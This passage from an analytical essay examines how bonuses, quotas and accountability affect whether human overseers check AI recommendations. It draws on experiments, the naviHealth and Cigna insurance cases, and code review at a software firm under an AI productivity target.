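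On the ten photographs where the AI was right and people usually struggled, the flat bonus cut acceptance of the AI's answers from 73.4% to 29.7%, yet accuracy rose slightly, from 81.4% to 84.1%. Copying helps explain this, since many people apparently declined the AI's answer and then entered it themselves.

The targeted bonus looks more useful on the ten photographs that the AI got wrong and people usually got right. Participants with the targeted bonus corrected 57.3% of these errors, compared with 49.9% in the baseline group and 48.2% with the flat bonus. Holstein and colleagues conclude that bonuses improve decisions if they direct effort to the cases where human judgement is most valuable.

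The evidence for better decisions is weaker than the paper's statistics suggest. The targeted bonus raised overall accuracy by one percentage point, or 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people in each group, that difference would normally give a *t*-statistic of about 0.5, far below the usual threshold of about 2. The paper reports 5.04. Its analysis gives more weight to participants with more precise results, and the test seems to have counted those weights as extra participants. By the same calculation, the larger gain on the AI's errors has a *t*-statistic of about 1.4, so it could easily be due to chance. The fall in acceptance was more than ten times as large as the overall gain in accuracy, in standard deviations, and would be clearly significant in an ordinary test.

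The evidence for the proposed explanation is similarly weak. Holstein and colleagues argue that the targeted bonus redirected effort, rather than simply making people try harder, because accuracy rose significantly only on photographs that carried a bonus. But it rose by 1.3 points on those photographs and by 1.0 point on the rest, a difference of only 0.3 points.

People with the targeted bonus also reported a higher mental workload than the baseline group and completed fewer photographs. Multiplying average accuracy by the average number completed gives about 15.4 correct answers per person, compared with 16.3 in the baseline group and 17.0 with the flat bonus. The targeted bonus might therefore suit an employer with a fixed number of cases and plenty of time better than one with a long queue.

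### Which behaviour each payment rewards

Holstein and colleagues paid people for answering without the AI. A bank has little reason to want this for its own sake, because it needs the officer's involvement to improve the decision. It could instead pay her for the overall accuracy of her decisions, for the errors she catches, or for doing better than the AI system would alone.

Suppose an AI system makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations and gets 90 right. The table shows what four officers would earn if each scheme paid £1 per unit. The careful officer catches six of the ten errors and wrongly overrides two correct recommendations, so 94 of the final decisions are right.

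| Officer | Overall accuracy | Catches | Beating the AI alone | Correct answers given "alone" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything unread | £90 | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Says she is answering alone, but copies the AI | £90 | £0 | £0 | £90 |
| Checks carefully | £94 | £6 | £4 | £94 |
| Reverses everything unread | £10 | £10 | −£80 | £10 |

Pay for overall accuracy gives the careful officer the most, but the £94 that officer earns is only £4 more than the next-highest amount. This scheme favours whatever produces the most correct decisions for the least effort, which will often be accepting the AI's recommendations. Pay for catches gives nothing to an officer who approves everything, but like the bank's simple catch bonus, it gives the most to one who reverses everything.

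If the bank pays an officer for doing better than the AI would alone, she earns money for each AI error she corrects and loses the same amount for each wrong override. She should then override only if she thinks the AI is more likely to be wrong than right. If missing an error does twice as much harm as spoiling a correct decision, the bank could pay £2 for each corrected error and deduct £1 for each wrong override. She should then override when she thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the AI is wrong.

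This scheme gives the officer the same reason to check each file as pay for overall accuracy does. Under both, a careful officer is £4 better off than one who approves everything. Unlike pay for overall accuracy, this scheme pays nothing for the 90 decisions the AI would have got right anyway. It is also easier to administer. When the officer agrees with the AI, they are either both right or both wrong, so the bank has to establish the correct answer only for the files where she overrode it.

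But the scheme depends on the bank being able to deduct money. If an officer's total cannot fall below zero, then once her wrong overrides outnumber her catches, another wrong override won't reduce her pay. She might start overriding freely in the hope of getting back above zero. The careful reader of 1,000 loan files, with 15 catches and 15 wrong overrides, would also earn nothing. That fairly reflects how much she improved accuracy, but it might not encourage her to read the next 1,000.

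Overseers can do better than the AI alone only on cases where they have something to add. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), people recruited on Prolific checked 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini for factual errors. Without assistance, they were right 75.1% of the time on average, while an AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time. If they had been paid for beating the fact-checker on the whole set, people who relied on their own judgement would on average have lost money. But the fact-checker had low confidence on 280 sentences and was right on only 60.5% of those, while a majority vote of several people was right on 71.3%. A bonus for beating the AI would give people a much better reason to work on these sentences.

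When Jain and colleagues combined the majority vote on these sentences with the fact-checker's ratings of the rest, accuracy over the whole set was 89.3%, compared with 87.7% for the fact-checker alone. Whether a bonus would increase such a gain depends on the task. Chien-Ju Ho and colleagues, whom Holstein and colleagues cite, found that performance pay improves the quality of online workers' output only in tasks where more effort produces better work.

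### When accuracy pay increases reliance on AI

Paying for accuracy can make people rely more on an AI system. In *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues (2024) asked almost 1,500 people to estimate prices with the help of an algorithm. Some received fixed pay, some were paid for their own performance, and others competed in a tournament. People relied on the algorithm more under both kinds of performance pay than under fixed pay.

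The result contrasts with experiments by Arkes and colleagues in 1986 and by Ashton in 1990, which Greiner and colleagues discuss. In those experiments, financial incentives seemed to encourage unproductive effort from people who would have done better to use the algorithm. Similar incentives have therefore pushed people both towards algorithms and away from them.

Neither response is necessarily a mistake. If an algorithm estimates prices better than a person does, someone who wants to be accurate should follow it more often. But an employer that pays for accuracy to get more independent checks may get fewer. The increase in reliance would do the most harm if people followed the algorithm as readily when it was wrong as when it was right, because their catch rate would then fall along with their false override rate.

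### Comparing experiments that pay differently

Researchers who study human–AI decisions usually pay their participants but rarely examine the effects of payment. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of online workers published up to November 2023. The researchers who ran these studies described a base payment in 83 of them and a bonus in 52, and mostly set the amounts by rule of thumb. Only 12 papers discussed how incentives might have affected the results, and eight did not mention payment.

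The bonuses in the review varied so much that the same check could earn participants very different amounts. Suppose a participant makes 20 decisions with an AI system's help and is deciding whether to look for one more error. The table applies four of the review's schemes to this task.

| Bonus | Value of correcting one more AI error |
|---|---|
| 5 cents for each correct answer | 5 cents |
| 5 cents for each correct answer, minus 2 cents for each wrong one | 7 cents |
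| $1 if one randomly chosen answer is correct | 5 cents on average |
| $5 if overall accuracy is above 65% | $5 if it is her fourteenth correct answer, otherwise nothing |

The last bonus is the largest, but it may give the weakest reason to check. If the AI is right on 15 of the 20 decisions, a participant can collect $5 by accepting all its answers. A researcher who then reports that people relied too much on AI may have measured the effect of the threshold. With a less accurate AI system, the same bonus could make people check carefully until they reached 14 correct answers, and then stop.

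Participants' beliefs about their pay can matter as much as the pay formula. In one reviewed study, researchers promised a $2 bonus to at least the top half of participants, ranked by thoroughness, and then paid it to everyone. Participants had a reason to compete even though their ranking did not affect who received the bonus. Only five of the 97 papers discussed how the researchers had explained the payments.

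Some newer bonuses reward a good method of checking. In *Confirmation bias (2025)*, a study of how people check AI assistants, researchers told some participants that they would earn £6 if another AI assistant became at least ten percentage points more accurate by imitating what they had done. This rewards participants for finding a method that works on other questions, so catching an error by luck does little to earn the bonus.

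Unsurprisingly, the few studies that deliberately varied pay reached different conclusions. Kaur and colleagues describe one in which rewards affected over-reliance and another in which the amount at stake had no effect on laypeople's trust in a model. The studies differed in their tasks and the outcomes they measured as well as in their payments, and people can change how often they follow a system without changing how much they say they trust it. The review proposes that researchers state what behaviour they want to encourage, test the payment in a pilot study and publish the reasons for their choice.

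Findings from online workers also may not apply to professionals, because a few pence can be a large share of what an online worker earns from a task but would mean little to a doctor or a judge. Holstein and colleagues suggest that bonuses for independent judgement could suit medical diagnosis, legal review and content moderation, where organisations already record individual decisions and often learn the outcome later. But they acknowledge that their experiment lasted only one session and that employees have other motives, such as promotion, relationships with colleagues and commitment to their profession. Laux and colleagues expected their annotators to find the work dull, so they did not have to worry that a bonus would crowd out any interest in it.

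A bank trying the targeted bonus would need an AI system whose stated confidence was reliable, because the officer would have little financial reason to question its confident errors. The bank would also have to give her enough time for each file. The annotators who could earn £3 spent 27% longer on each image, and an officer with a fixed number of files to finish by the end of the day might not be able to do the same.

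## Targets and workloads that discourage checking

A higher daily quota leaves the loan officer less time for each file. Suppose she works seven hours a day and needs 20 seconds to open a file and record a decision, even if she reads nothing. A careful check takes another three minutes and finds 80% of errors. The table shows what she can achieve under three daily quotas if she spends all her remaining time on careful checks.

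| Files per day | Seconds per file | Files she can check carefully | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126 | 200 | 126 | 80% |
| 280 | 90 | 108 | 31% |
| 560 | 45 | 77 | 11% |

With 280 files, she misses more than two thirds of the errors, however much she wants to find them. Doubling the quota to 560 cuts her catch rate by almost two thirds, because she spends more of the day opening and closing files. A bonus might, at most, encourage her to check the riskiest files.

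The quota also discourages overrides. If she has to spend five minutes explaining each one, she loses enough time to check nearly two more files. Accepting a recommendation takes no extra time, so the easiest way to meet the quota is to agree with the AI system.

### The multitask problem

A reward for speed can reduce checking even when the officer has enough time. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this in 1991 as a multitask problem. When an employer can measure only some of the tasks in a job, rewarding those tasks draws effort away from the others.

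Suppose the bank replaces the quota with a payment of 5p for every file the officer closes, and she has a long queue. In the three minutes it takes to check one file, she could close nine others unread, so the check costs her 45p in lost pay. If 1% of the system's recommendations are wrong, she finds one error in every 125 careful checks. To replace the lost pay, the bank would have to give her about £56 for each confirmed error she finds, and more to reward her effort.

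Holmström and Milgrom's analysis implies that the bank should weaken the reward for speed. If the bank can't measure care, a fixed wage may produce better work overall than paying per file, even though files are easy to count. But this works only if the officer takes some care without being rewarded for it, because she finds the work interesting or is concerned about the applicants.

The officer might leave files unread because she has too little time or because she is rewarded for speed. The bank could find out which by giving her an extra hour. If she had been short of time, she would use the hour to check about 20 more of the files she had already opened. If she cared only about the 5p, she would use it to close another 180 unread.

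### Staying close to the prediction at naviHealth

In the United States, private insurers run Medicare Advantage plans, an alternative to public Medicare insurance for older and disabled people. naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, helps several of these insurers decide how long to pay for a patient's rehabilitation in a nursing home. Its nH Predict algorithm compares the patient with six million others in a database and predicts a length of stay. A case manager, often a nurse or therapist, collects the medical records and recommends either more care or an end to payment. One of the company's doctors makes the final decision to stop paying.

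Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, obtained internal documents listing the case managers' performance goals. In 2022, naviHealth wanted them to keep patients' stays within 3% of the length the algorithm predicted. Under Patrick Conway, who ran the UnitedHealth unit that oversaw naviHealth, the company narrowed this to less than 1% for 2023.

The company applied the target to a case manager's patients as a group. If the algorithm predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, their stays could total no more than 101 days. One case manager had 27 patients when she spoke to STAT, and the algorithm had predicted a 17-day stay for one of them. If all 27 had the same prediction, the 1% target would allow about four and a half extra days in total, so a single five-day extension would exceed it unless another patient left early. The 3% target would have allowed almost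 14 days. The two figures may not be fully comparable, because the 2023 target of 1% counted patients who left unusually soon, which makes it easier to meet, while the 2022 document with the 3% target did not mention them.

This target threatened oversight more directly than a speed quota would, because naviHealth was measuring agreement with the algorithm. A case manager with unlimited time would still miss the target if she obtained the extra days her patients needed. The target discouraged only overrides that lengthened a stay, since sending a patient home early made it easier to meet.

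Case managers were also short of time. The case manager with 27 patients had recently had 40, and said it was impossible to process every case correctly. The doctors above them may not have been checking carefully either. In 2021, employees complained that a doctor kept overturning their recommendations for continued care. A supervisor replied that the doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing." naviHealth told STAT that it did not know of these complaints and that it trained its doctors to read all the documents in a case.

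The company did not deny that the target existed but disputed how managers used it. Former employees said that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal. One of them, Amber Lynch, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including this one, and for filing documents late. A spokesperson said that the target was one of several measures and that supervisors would not judge an employee on it alone or apply it to an individual patient's care. UnitedHealth denied that naviHealth gave employees incentives to use a tool to deny care, and said its doctors based denials on Medicare's criteria.

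The documents are therefore good evidence of what naviHealth measured. The claim that the target caused doctors to end payments too early rests on the accounts of former employees, patients and their families, and no court had ruled on it by March 2026, when National Law Review published *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer’s Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026). The article covers a Minnesota lawsuit in which the estate of a patient named Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used AI to deny claims without human review. The court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and how the company oversees its use of AI, but refused the plaintiffs' request for documents about the incentives naviHealth gave employees to use the algorithm. Those documents would have been the most useful for judging the target's effect.

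Since January 2024, Medicare's rules have explicitly required these insurers to consider each patient's circumstances instead of relying on an algorithm that ignores them. Regulators told STAT that a predicted length of stay cannot by itself justify ending payment, and that a qualified clinician must reassess the patient first. A target for staff could undermine that reassessment even if a clinician always did it.

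### Denials in 1.2 seconds at Cigna

The US insurer Cigna uses a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to check claims against a list of the diagnoses for which it covers each treatment. If the diagnosis on a claim is not on the list for that treatment, the system flags the claim for denial and sends it to a company doctor. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal records, that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

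That comes to about 100 hours of work. Spending four minutes on each claim would have taken 20,000 hours. Former employees said doctors signed the denials in batches without seeing the patients' records. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the system, also said no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. He argued that individual reviews would be an administrative burden and require Cigna to hire many more doctors.

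Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had handled, but ProPublica did not report a speed target. If the former employees are right, Cigna would not have needed one to get these results. A doctor who signs 50 denials at once without opening a file lacks what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access; she is not skipping a check because of a reward for speed. A bonus for accuracy would not help much unless Cigna also gave her the records and the time to read them.

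Cigna told ProPublica that the outlet's reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that it was incorrect to say doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a later rebuttal, Cigna (2023) said PxDx was software that matches codes and involved neither AI nor an algorithm. It added that the review happens after treatment, so it does not stop patients receiving care, and that most patients face no additional costs. Whether or not PxDx counts as AI, a doctor who signs its denials is in much the same position as an overseer approving an AI system's recommendations.

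Cigna members have sued the company in a federal court in California. According to The Hospitalist, they allege that it broke state rules requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim. Hoff (2026) reported in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that on 30 October 2026 they asked the court to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people. Granting that request would not settle whether Cigna broke the law.

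Cigna did measure speed in another part of its doctors' work, reviewing cases that nurses had marked for denial or were unsure about. These cases did not involve PxDx, but they are a clearer example of the multitask problem. For *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, Rucker and Armstrong (2024) obtained the monthly dashboards that Cigna shared with more than 70 of its doctors. The dashboards listed a "handle time" for each type of case, such as four minutes for deciding whether to approve a treatment in advance, and gave each doctor what looked like a productivity score.

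The reporters could reproduce most of the scores by multiplying a doctor's cases by their handle times and dividing by the hours she had worked. A doctor who spent four minutes on each four-minute case would score 100%, and one who spent ten would score 40%. Catching a nurse's mistake did not raise the score. Cigna said that the formula might be inaccurate and that the reporters' copy of the dashboard was wrong, but did not explain how.

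Debby Day, one of these doctors, scored poorly. She said she had caught serious errors in nurses' files, including a request to scan an injured hip that a nurse had treated as a request to scan the neck. In October 2020, Cigna told her to raise her score to at least 70% or risk losing her job. If all her cases were allotted four minutes, she would have had to finish each in about 5 minutes 43 seconds to reach that score. Day said she and others had asked how often appeals overturned the doctors' decisions, but nobody would tell them.

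Her manager had told her in a 2019 email that case volume was a factor in raises, bonuses and share awards. Cigna denied tying doctors' pay to denials or handle times. It said it used the dashboard mainly to plan staffing, that the handle times were averages rather than limits, and that it expected thorough reviews. But the email and the improvement plan are strong evidence that speed affected how Cigna judged at least one doctor. They do not show how many wrong decisions resulted.

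Pressure to work quickly favours whichever decision takes less time, and Cigna and its former doctors disagreed about which that was. Day and another former Cigna doctor said denials were faster because they could paste in the nurse's wording. Cigna said it would be far quicker to approve everything, since a denial requires a letter and a closer look at the medical evidence. If Day was right, the dashboard encouraged doctors to accept the nurses' recommendations, including the mistaken ones.

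### Code review after a target to double output

The evidence from the two insurers comes mostly from leaked documents and former employees. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a software firm's own records to study 802 of its developers. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of proposed code changes that colleagues usually review before someone merges them.

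By April 2026, each active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the average for the first four months of 2025. The firm attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI. Its total pull requests had grown to 3.1 times the earlier level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so the average reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

Humans reviewed 89% of pull requests at first and 68% by the end, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human reviewers wrote comments on about 39% of pull requests at first and 21% by the end. The rough estimates below combine these percentages with the growth in volume.

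| For every 100 pull requests before the target | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 310 |
| A human reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A human approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers as a group commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that went without human review rose about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. A reviewer may read carefully, find nothing wrong and approve silently, but it seems unlikely that reviewers read twice as much code just as carefully.

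He and colleagues also compared review times for pull requests by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. Those the firm attributed to AI took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision. This includes any time the code spent waiting in a queue, so it does not show how long reviewers spent reading. AI-attributed pull requests also received about 9% more human comments than similar ones, so reviewers do not seem to have singled them out for less attention.

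The target gave developers little reason to review carefully. It counted merged code, so an hour spent reading a colleague's work raised the count only if it led to a merge, and it took time the reviewer could have spent writing more code of her own. The study by He and colleagues does not isolate the effect of this incentive, because workload, AI tools and the firm's procedures all changed together. Late in the study, for example, the firm began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, so reviewers who never saw those changes were not neglecting them.

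Other evidence suggests that less thorough review also occurs outside firms with such a target. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, reports that human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell for pull requests written with and without AI. Longer pull requests could explain part of the fall, since the rate halves when a reviewer writes the same number of comments on twice as much code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that, in the open-source projects it studied, 79% of the merged pull requests that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

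### Why a flat revert rate does not show that care was maintained

When merged code causes trouble, developers sometimes submit a revert, which undoes the change. At the software firm, reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, whereas they might have become more common if reviewers had become much less careful. The share of pull requests that developers merged stayed fairly steady, slipping from 91% to 85%. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out some loss of quality.

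The revert rate depends on how often the submitted code is wrong, how many errors reviewers miss, and how many of the missed errors somebody later notices and undoes. Suppose that 4% of pull requests once contained a serious error and reviewers caught half of those, so 2% of pull requests brought an error into the product. If AI tools cut the share with errors to 3% but reviewers now catch only a third of those, 2% of pull requests still bring an error into the product. The revert rate could therefore stay the same even though reviewers had become less careful.

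AI reviewers may also have caught errors that humans missed, which would improve the product but would not show that the humans were checking. Problems may go unnoticed more often when fewer people read the code. Developers can also fix an error with a new change instead of a revert, and some defects take longer to appear than the study lasted.

Bug fixes might therefore be more informative. He and colleagues used a model to estimate that, at the levels of AI use seen in April 2026, developers submitted 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. This could mean that AI-written code had more defects, or that developers finally had time to repair old ones. To test the first possibility, the researchers checked what developers submitted in the week after an AI-attributed pull request. Developers were more likely to submit a bug fix, but also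 more likely to submit a new feature by almost the same amount, so they were probably just busier. The test is rough because the data did not show whether a fix changed the same file as the earlier pull request.

A better test than the revert rate would be to ask experienced developers to reread a random sample of code merged before and after the target was introduced, without knowing when it was written or who had approved it. If they found more errors in the later code that a reviewer should have caught, that would be evidence that review had become less careful, which a revert rate cannot provide.

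### When a low override rate is a bad sign

The bank has a similar problem if its officers override only 1% of recommendations. They may have little to correct, or they may be approving files unread to meet a quota. Both banks below would record 100 overrides in 10,000 files, assuming every override is right.

| | Good AI system, careful officers | Poor AI system, hurried officers |
|---|---|---|
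| Errors by the AI system | 125 | 1,000 |
| Overrides | 100 | 100 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 10% |
| Errors left | 25 | 900 |

To tell these banks apart, someone has to measure how often the AI system is wrong without relying on the officers' overrides. A bank could draw files at random and have experienced staff decide them without seeing the recommendation or working to a quota. Officers catch an error only when they override a recommendation, so the share of errors they catch can be no higher than the override rate divided by the error rate. If officers override 1% of recommendations and the system is wrong 10% of the time, they catch at most a tenth of its errors, and fewer if some of their overrides are mistaken.

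Appeals can give a badly misleading estimate of how many denials are wrong, because they aren't a random sample. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* traces the widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate to the Lokken complaint. The plaintiffs allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed their denials, and that about 90% of those appeals succeeded. Out of 100,000 denials, that would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody would have re-examined the other 99,800 denials, so the number of wrong ones could be anywhere from 180 to 99,980. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make the 90% figure too high for denials in general. Even so, a reversal rate that high is a good reason to examine a random sample of the rest.

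If case managers have to keep patients' stays within 1% of what naviHealth's algorithm predicts, a close match does not show that the algorithm is accurate, because it may only show that the managers met their target. Testing its accuracy requires comparing its predictions with how long patients needed care, as judged by clinicians who do not know what it predicted.

Computer logs can also help show whether officers are checking files. If officers approve files faster than anyone could read them, or without opening them, a low override rate is little evidence of how well the AI system works. A drop in overrides towards the end of a shift, when the mix of files has not changed, would suggest that officers were hurrying to meet the quota. But an officer may leave a file open while she does something else, so long reading times do not prove that she is checking well.

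The most convincing evidence would come from changing the quota while keeping the AI system and the types of case the same. The bank could randomly give half its officers a smaller quota for a month, then have a reviewer who doesn't know which officers had it check the overrides from both groups. If officers with the smaller quota override more often and most of their additional overrides are right, the normal quota has been preventing useful checks. If most are wrong, the extra time has mainly led officers to change decisions that were already correct. If the override rate hardly changes, the system may be as good as it looks, or the officers may have another reason to agree with it, such as fear of being blamed for a wrong override.

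## Being answerable for the decision

An officer who fears blame for a wrong override has a reason to agree with the AI system even when she has time to check it. Employers and lawmakers usually expect blame to make her read the file before she signs instead, so they put her name on the decision. Whether she reads it depends partly on what she has to answer for, and to whom.

### Responsibility, accountability and liability

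Suppose the bank's loan officer accepts a recommendation to refuse a loan, and the applicant turns out to have a second income that the system ignored. She was responsible for checking the file because it was part of her job. She is accountable if someone, such as her manager, can require her to explain and justify the decision. Legal liability means that a court or regulator can make someone pay damages or a fine, and the liable party may be the bank rather than the officer.

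Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, separate responsibility from accountability in much the same way. They add that people can take on responsibility themselves, whereas accountability often comes from a law or an employer. An officer may feel responsible for her applicants even though nobody will ever ask her about them, while her manager may have to account for thousands of decisions he had no part in.

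### Sharing a decision with a machine

People who share a task often feel less responsible for it, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. They may also put in less effort. In *Automation*, a report on her research for NASA, Skitka describes a 1989 experiment in which people watched a screen for brief flashes. Those in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as those working alone. Kupfer and colleagues argue that the same thing happens when a person shares a decision with an AI system.

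Skitka's own experiments used a simple flight simulator. She asked 80 students to respond to 100 events that appeared on gauges and a map, and gave half of them an automated aid that announced most of the events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although Skitka had told them that the gauges were always right and the aid was not. They still performed better overall, with about 89 correct responses compared with about 84 for students without the aid.

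Afterwards, Skitka asked the students who had the aid whether it had allowed them to "off-load responsibility". Those who agreed more strongly had made more errors, with a correlation of 0.44 for missing events and 0.66 for following wrong instructions. This fits diffusion of responsibility, but the analysis includes only 39 students, and they answered after finishing the task. A student who had relied on the aid for another reason, such as believing it was accurate, might also have described that as off-loading.

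In a second experiment, 144 students worked on the same task either alone or in pairs, and both members of a pair were responsible for watching the instruments. The pairs did not make significantly fewer errors than students working alone. The second student also had a sheet of multiplication problems, so distraction may explain this as well as diffusion of responsibility.

The same experiment tested whether a duty to check was enough. Skitka told some students that they could verify the aid's instructions and others that they had to. Students with the duty followed an average of 3.31 of the six wrong instructions and the others followed 3.84, a difference too small to rule out chance. The duty gave them responsibility in the sense above, but Skitka's order to check did not include a requirement to justify anything afterwards.

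### Telling people they will have to explain

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick added that requirement in an experiment published in 2000, also with a flight simulation. Kupfer and colleagues report that making people accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions led them to check the automated aid more and make better decisions. Both kinds of accountability cover errors that the aid caused. An officer who answers only for how many files she closes has no similar reason to look for errors.

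*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar benefit. In that experiment, 52 students tried to identify targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students whom the researchers held accountable.

In *Automation Bias*, by contrast, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put professional airline pilots through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed, and found that making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots already answer to an airline and a regulator every working day, so having to explain themselves to an experimenter may add little. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but the researchers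 found this only when they looked back through the data, and careful people may be more likely to say that they feel accountable.

*Check the box!* tested accountability in hiring. Kupfer and colleagues asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to imagine working in human resources. For each of two jobs, they had to choose five of ten applicants using a dashboard that rated each applicant's suitability. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one, and participants could discover these errors only by opening the applicants' own pages.

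One group received basic instructions. Another also read that similar systems had made errors and that they should check all the relevant information. The responsibility group read that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, protects applicants from purely automated decisions, so they had to verify the dashboard's assessment. They also read that they were responsible for the choice. The researchers told them that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards, which made them accountable as well as responsible.

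| | Basic instructions | Warning about errors | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 28 | 33 | 32 |
| Detail pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detail pages opened, second job | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

The responsibility group did not check significantly more or choose better applicants than the group with basic instructions. The warning made people check more on some measures, but they didn't choose significantly better applicants either. Checking still seems to have helped, since people who opened more of the applicants' pages tended to choose better.

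This is weak evidence that accountability does nothing. Kupfer and colleagues wanted to detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, but a comparison between two groups of about 30 would do so only about a third of the time. For detail pages on the first job, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 3.9 fewer in the responsibility group to 8.2 more, so the result is compatible with accountability doubling the amount of checking. The task was also so easy that every group averaged more than four suitable applicants out of five, which left little room to improve.

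It is also unclear how much more responsible the responsibility group felt. The researchers asked everyone whether they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible "due to the GDPR". The responsibility group agreed more, at 3.50 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64 for the group with basic instructions. But only the responsibility group had read about the GDPR in its instructions, so the others had little reason to agree. Kupfer and colleagues add that people in experiments expect someone to evaluate them, so the comparison group may feel accountable too, a problem Skitka had also met.

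Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, tried to compare people who felt accountable for their decisions with people who did not. He told half of 40 participants in a computer simulation that he would interview them afterwards, and the other half that he was not collecting data. The groups differed on three of eleven measures, including their scores in the game, but not significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. Because the second group thought nobody was recording anything, the differences may have come more from the first group feeling watched than from expecting an interview.

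Wilkins also points out that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last, because most experiments are short. An officer who expects questions about her first file may read it closely. If nobody asks her anything for a year, she will probably stop expecting questions.

None of these experiments used a current AI system. Kupfer and colleagues built their own dashboard and planted its errors. A newer system might write a paragraph explaining each recommendation, which an officer could repeat when her manager asked for her reasons. Justifying the decision would then require much less thought.

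### Answering for the outcome or the procedure

A manager can hold the officer to account for how her decisions turned out or for how she made them. If the AI system rarely errs, the manager learns little about her diligence from outcomes, because even an officer who approves everything unread will usually be right. If the manager instead asks which documents she opened and what she concluded from them, the officer will find it hard to hide that she left files unread.

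Kupfer and colleagues cite earlier research in which people performed better when they were responsible for the decision process, but not when they were responsible for the outcome. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) reports three experiments in which people made judgements from several pieces of information. Those accountable for the process consistently made better judgements than those accountable for the outcome when the task was simple, but not when it was complex.

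In a simple task of this kind, each piece of information counts separately. Every missed payment, for example, makes a loan somewhat riskier. In a complex task, the meaning of each piece depends on the others. Irregular income may be a bad sign in an applicant with no savings and harmless in one with plenty. The bank keeps a person in the process partly to judge such combinations, so asking about her procedure may help least in the cases where the bank most needs her judgement. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, also warn of blind spots in the research that favours process accountability.

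The effect of accountability also depends on its timing and audience. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed research on when accountability reduces bias, does nothing or makes bias worse. In Wilkins's summary, it found that accountability usually helped most when people learned of it before deciding and did not know their audience. Someone who learns afterwards that she must explain herself can only defend what she has already done. If she knows what her audience thinks, she can choose the decision it will like.

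*Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about advertising copy with real employees of several agencies. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise what was acceptable to the people they answered to instead of the most accurate information. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, likewise note that anticipating a third party's preferences can lead to worse decisions, even though accountable people often try harder. A loan officer whose manager championed the AI system can probably guess that the manager would prefer to see its recommendations accepted.

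A bank can create the same pressure through its forms. If it asks the officer for written reasons only when she overrides the system, she is accountable for disagreeing with it but not for agreeing. The bank could instead tell her in advance that it will pick files at random and ask for her reasons whatever she decided. To stop her from tailoring those reasons to the reviewers' views, it could choose reviewers whose opinion of the system she doesn't know.

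### Why blame can favour the recommendation

The officer may expect more blame for a wrong override than for a wrong approval, because the override is her own decision. If she approves a wrong recommendation, she can say that she followed the system and that it is usually right.

Let *B*<sub>O</sub> be the blame she expects for a wrong override, *B*<sub>F</sub> the blame for following a wrong recommendation, and *p* the probability, in her judgement, that the recommendation is wrong. If she cares only about blame, she will override when *pB*<sub>F</sub> is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*<sub>O</sub>, which means when

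*p* > *B*<sub>O</sub>/(*B*<sub>O</sub> + *B*<sub>F</sub>).

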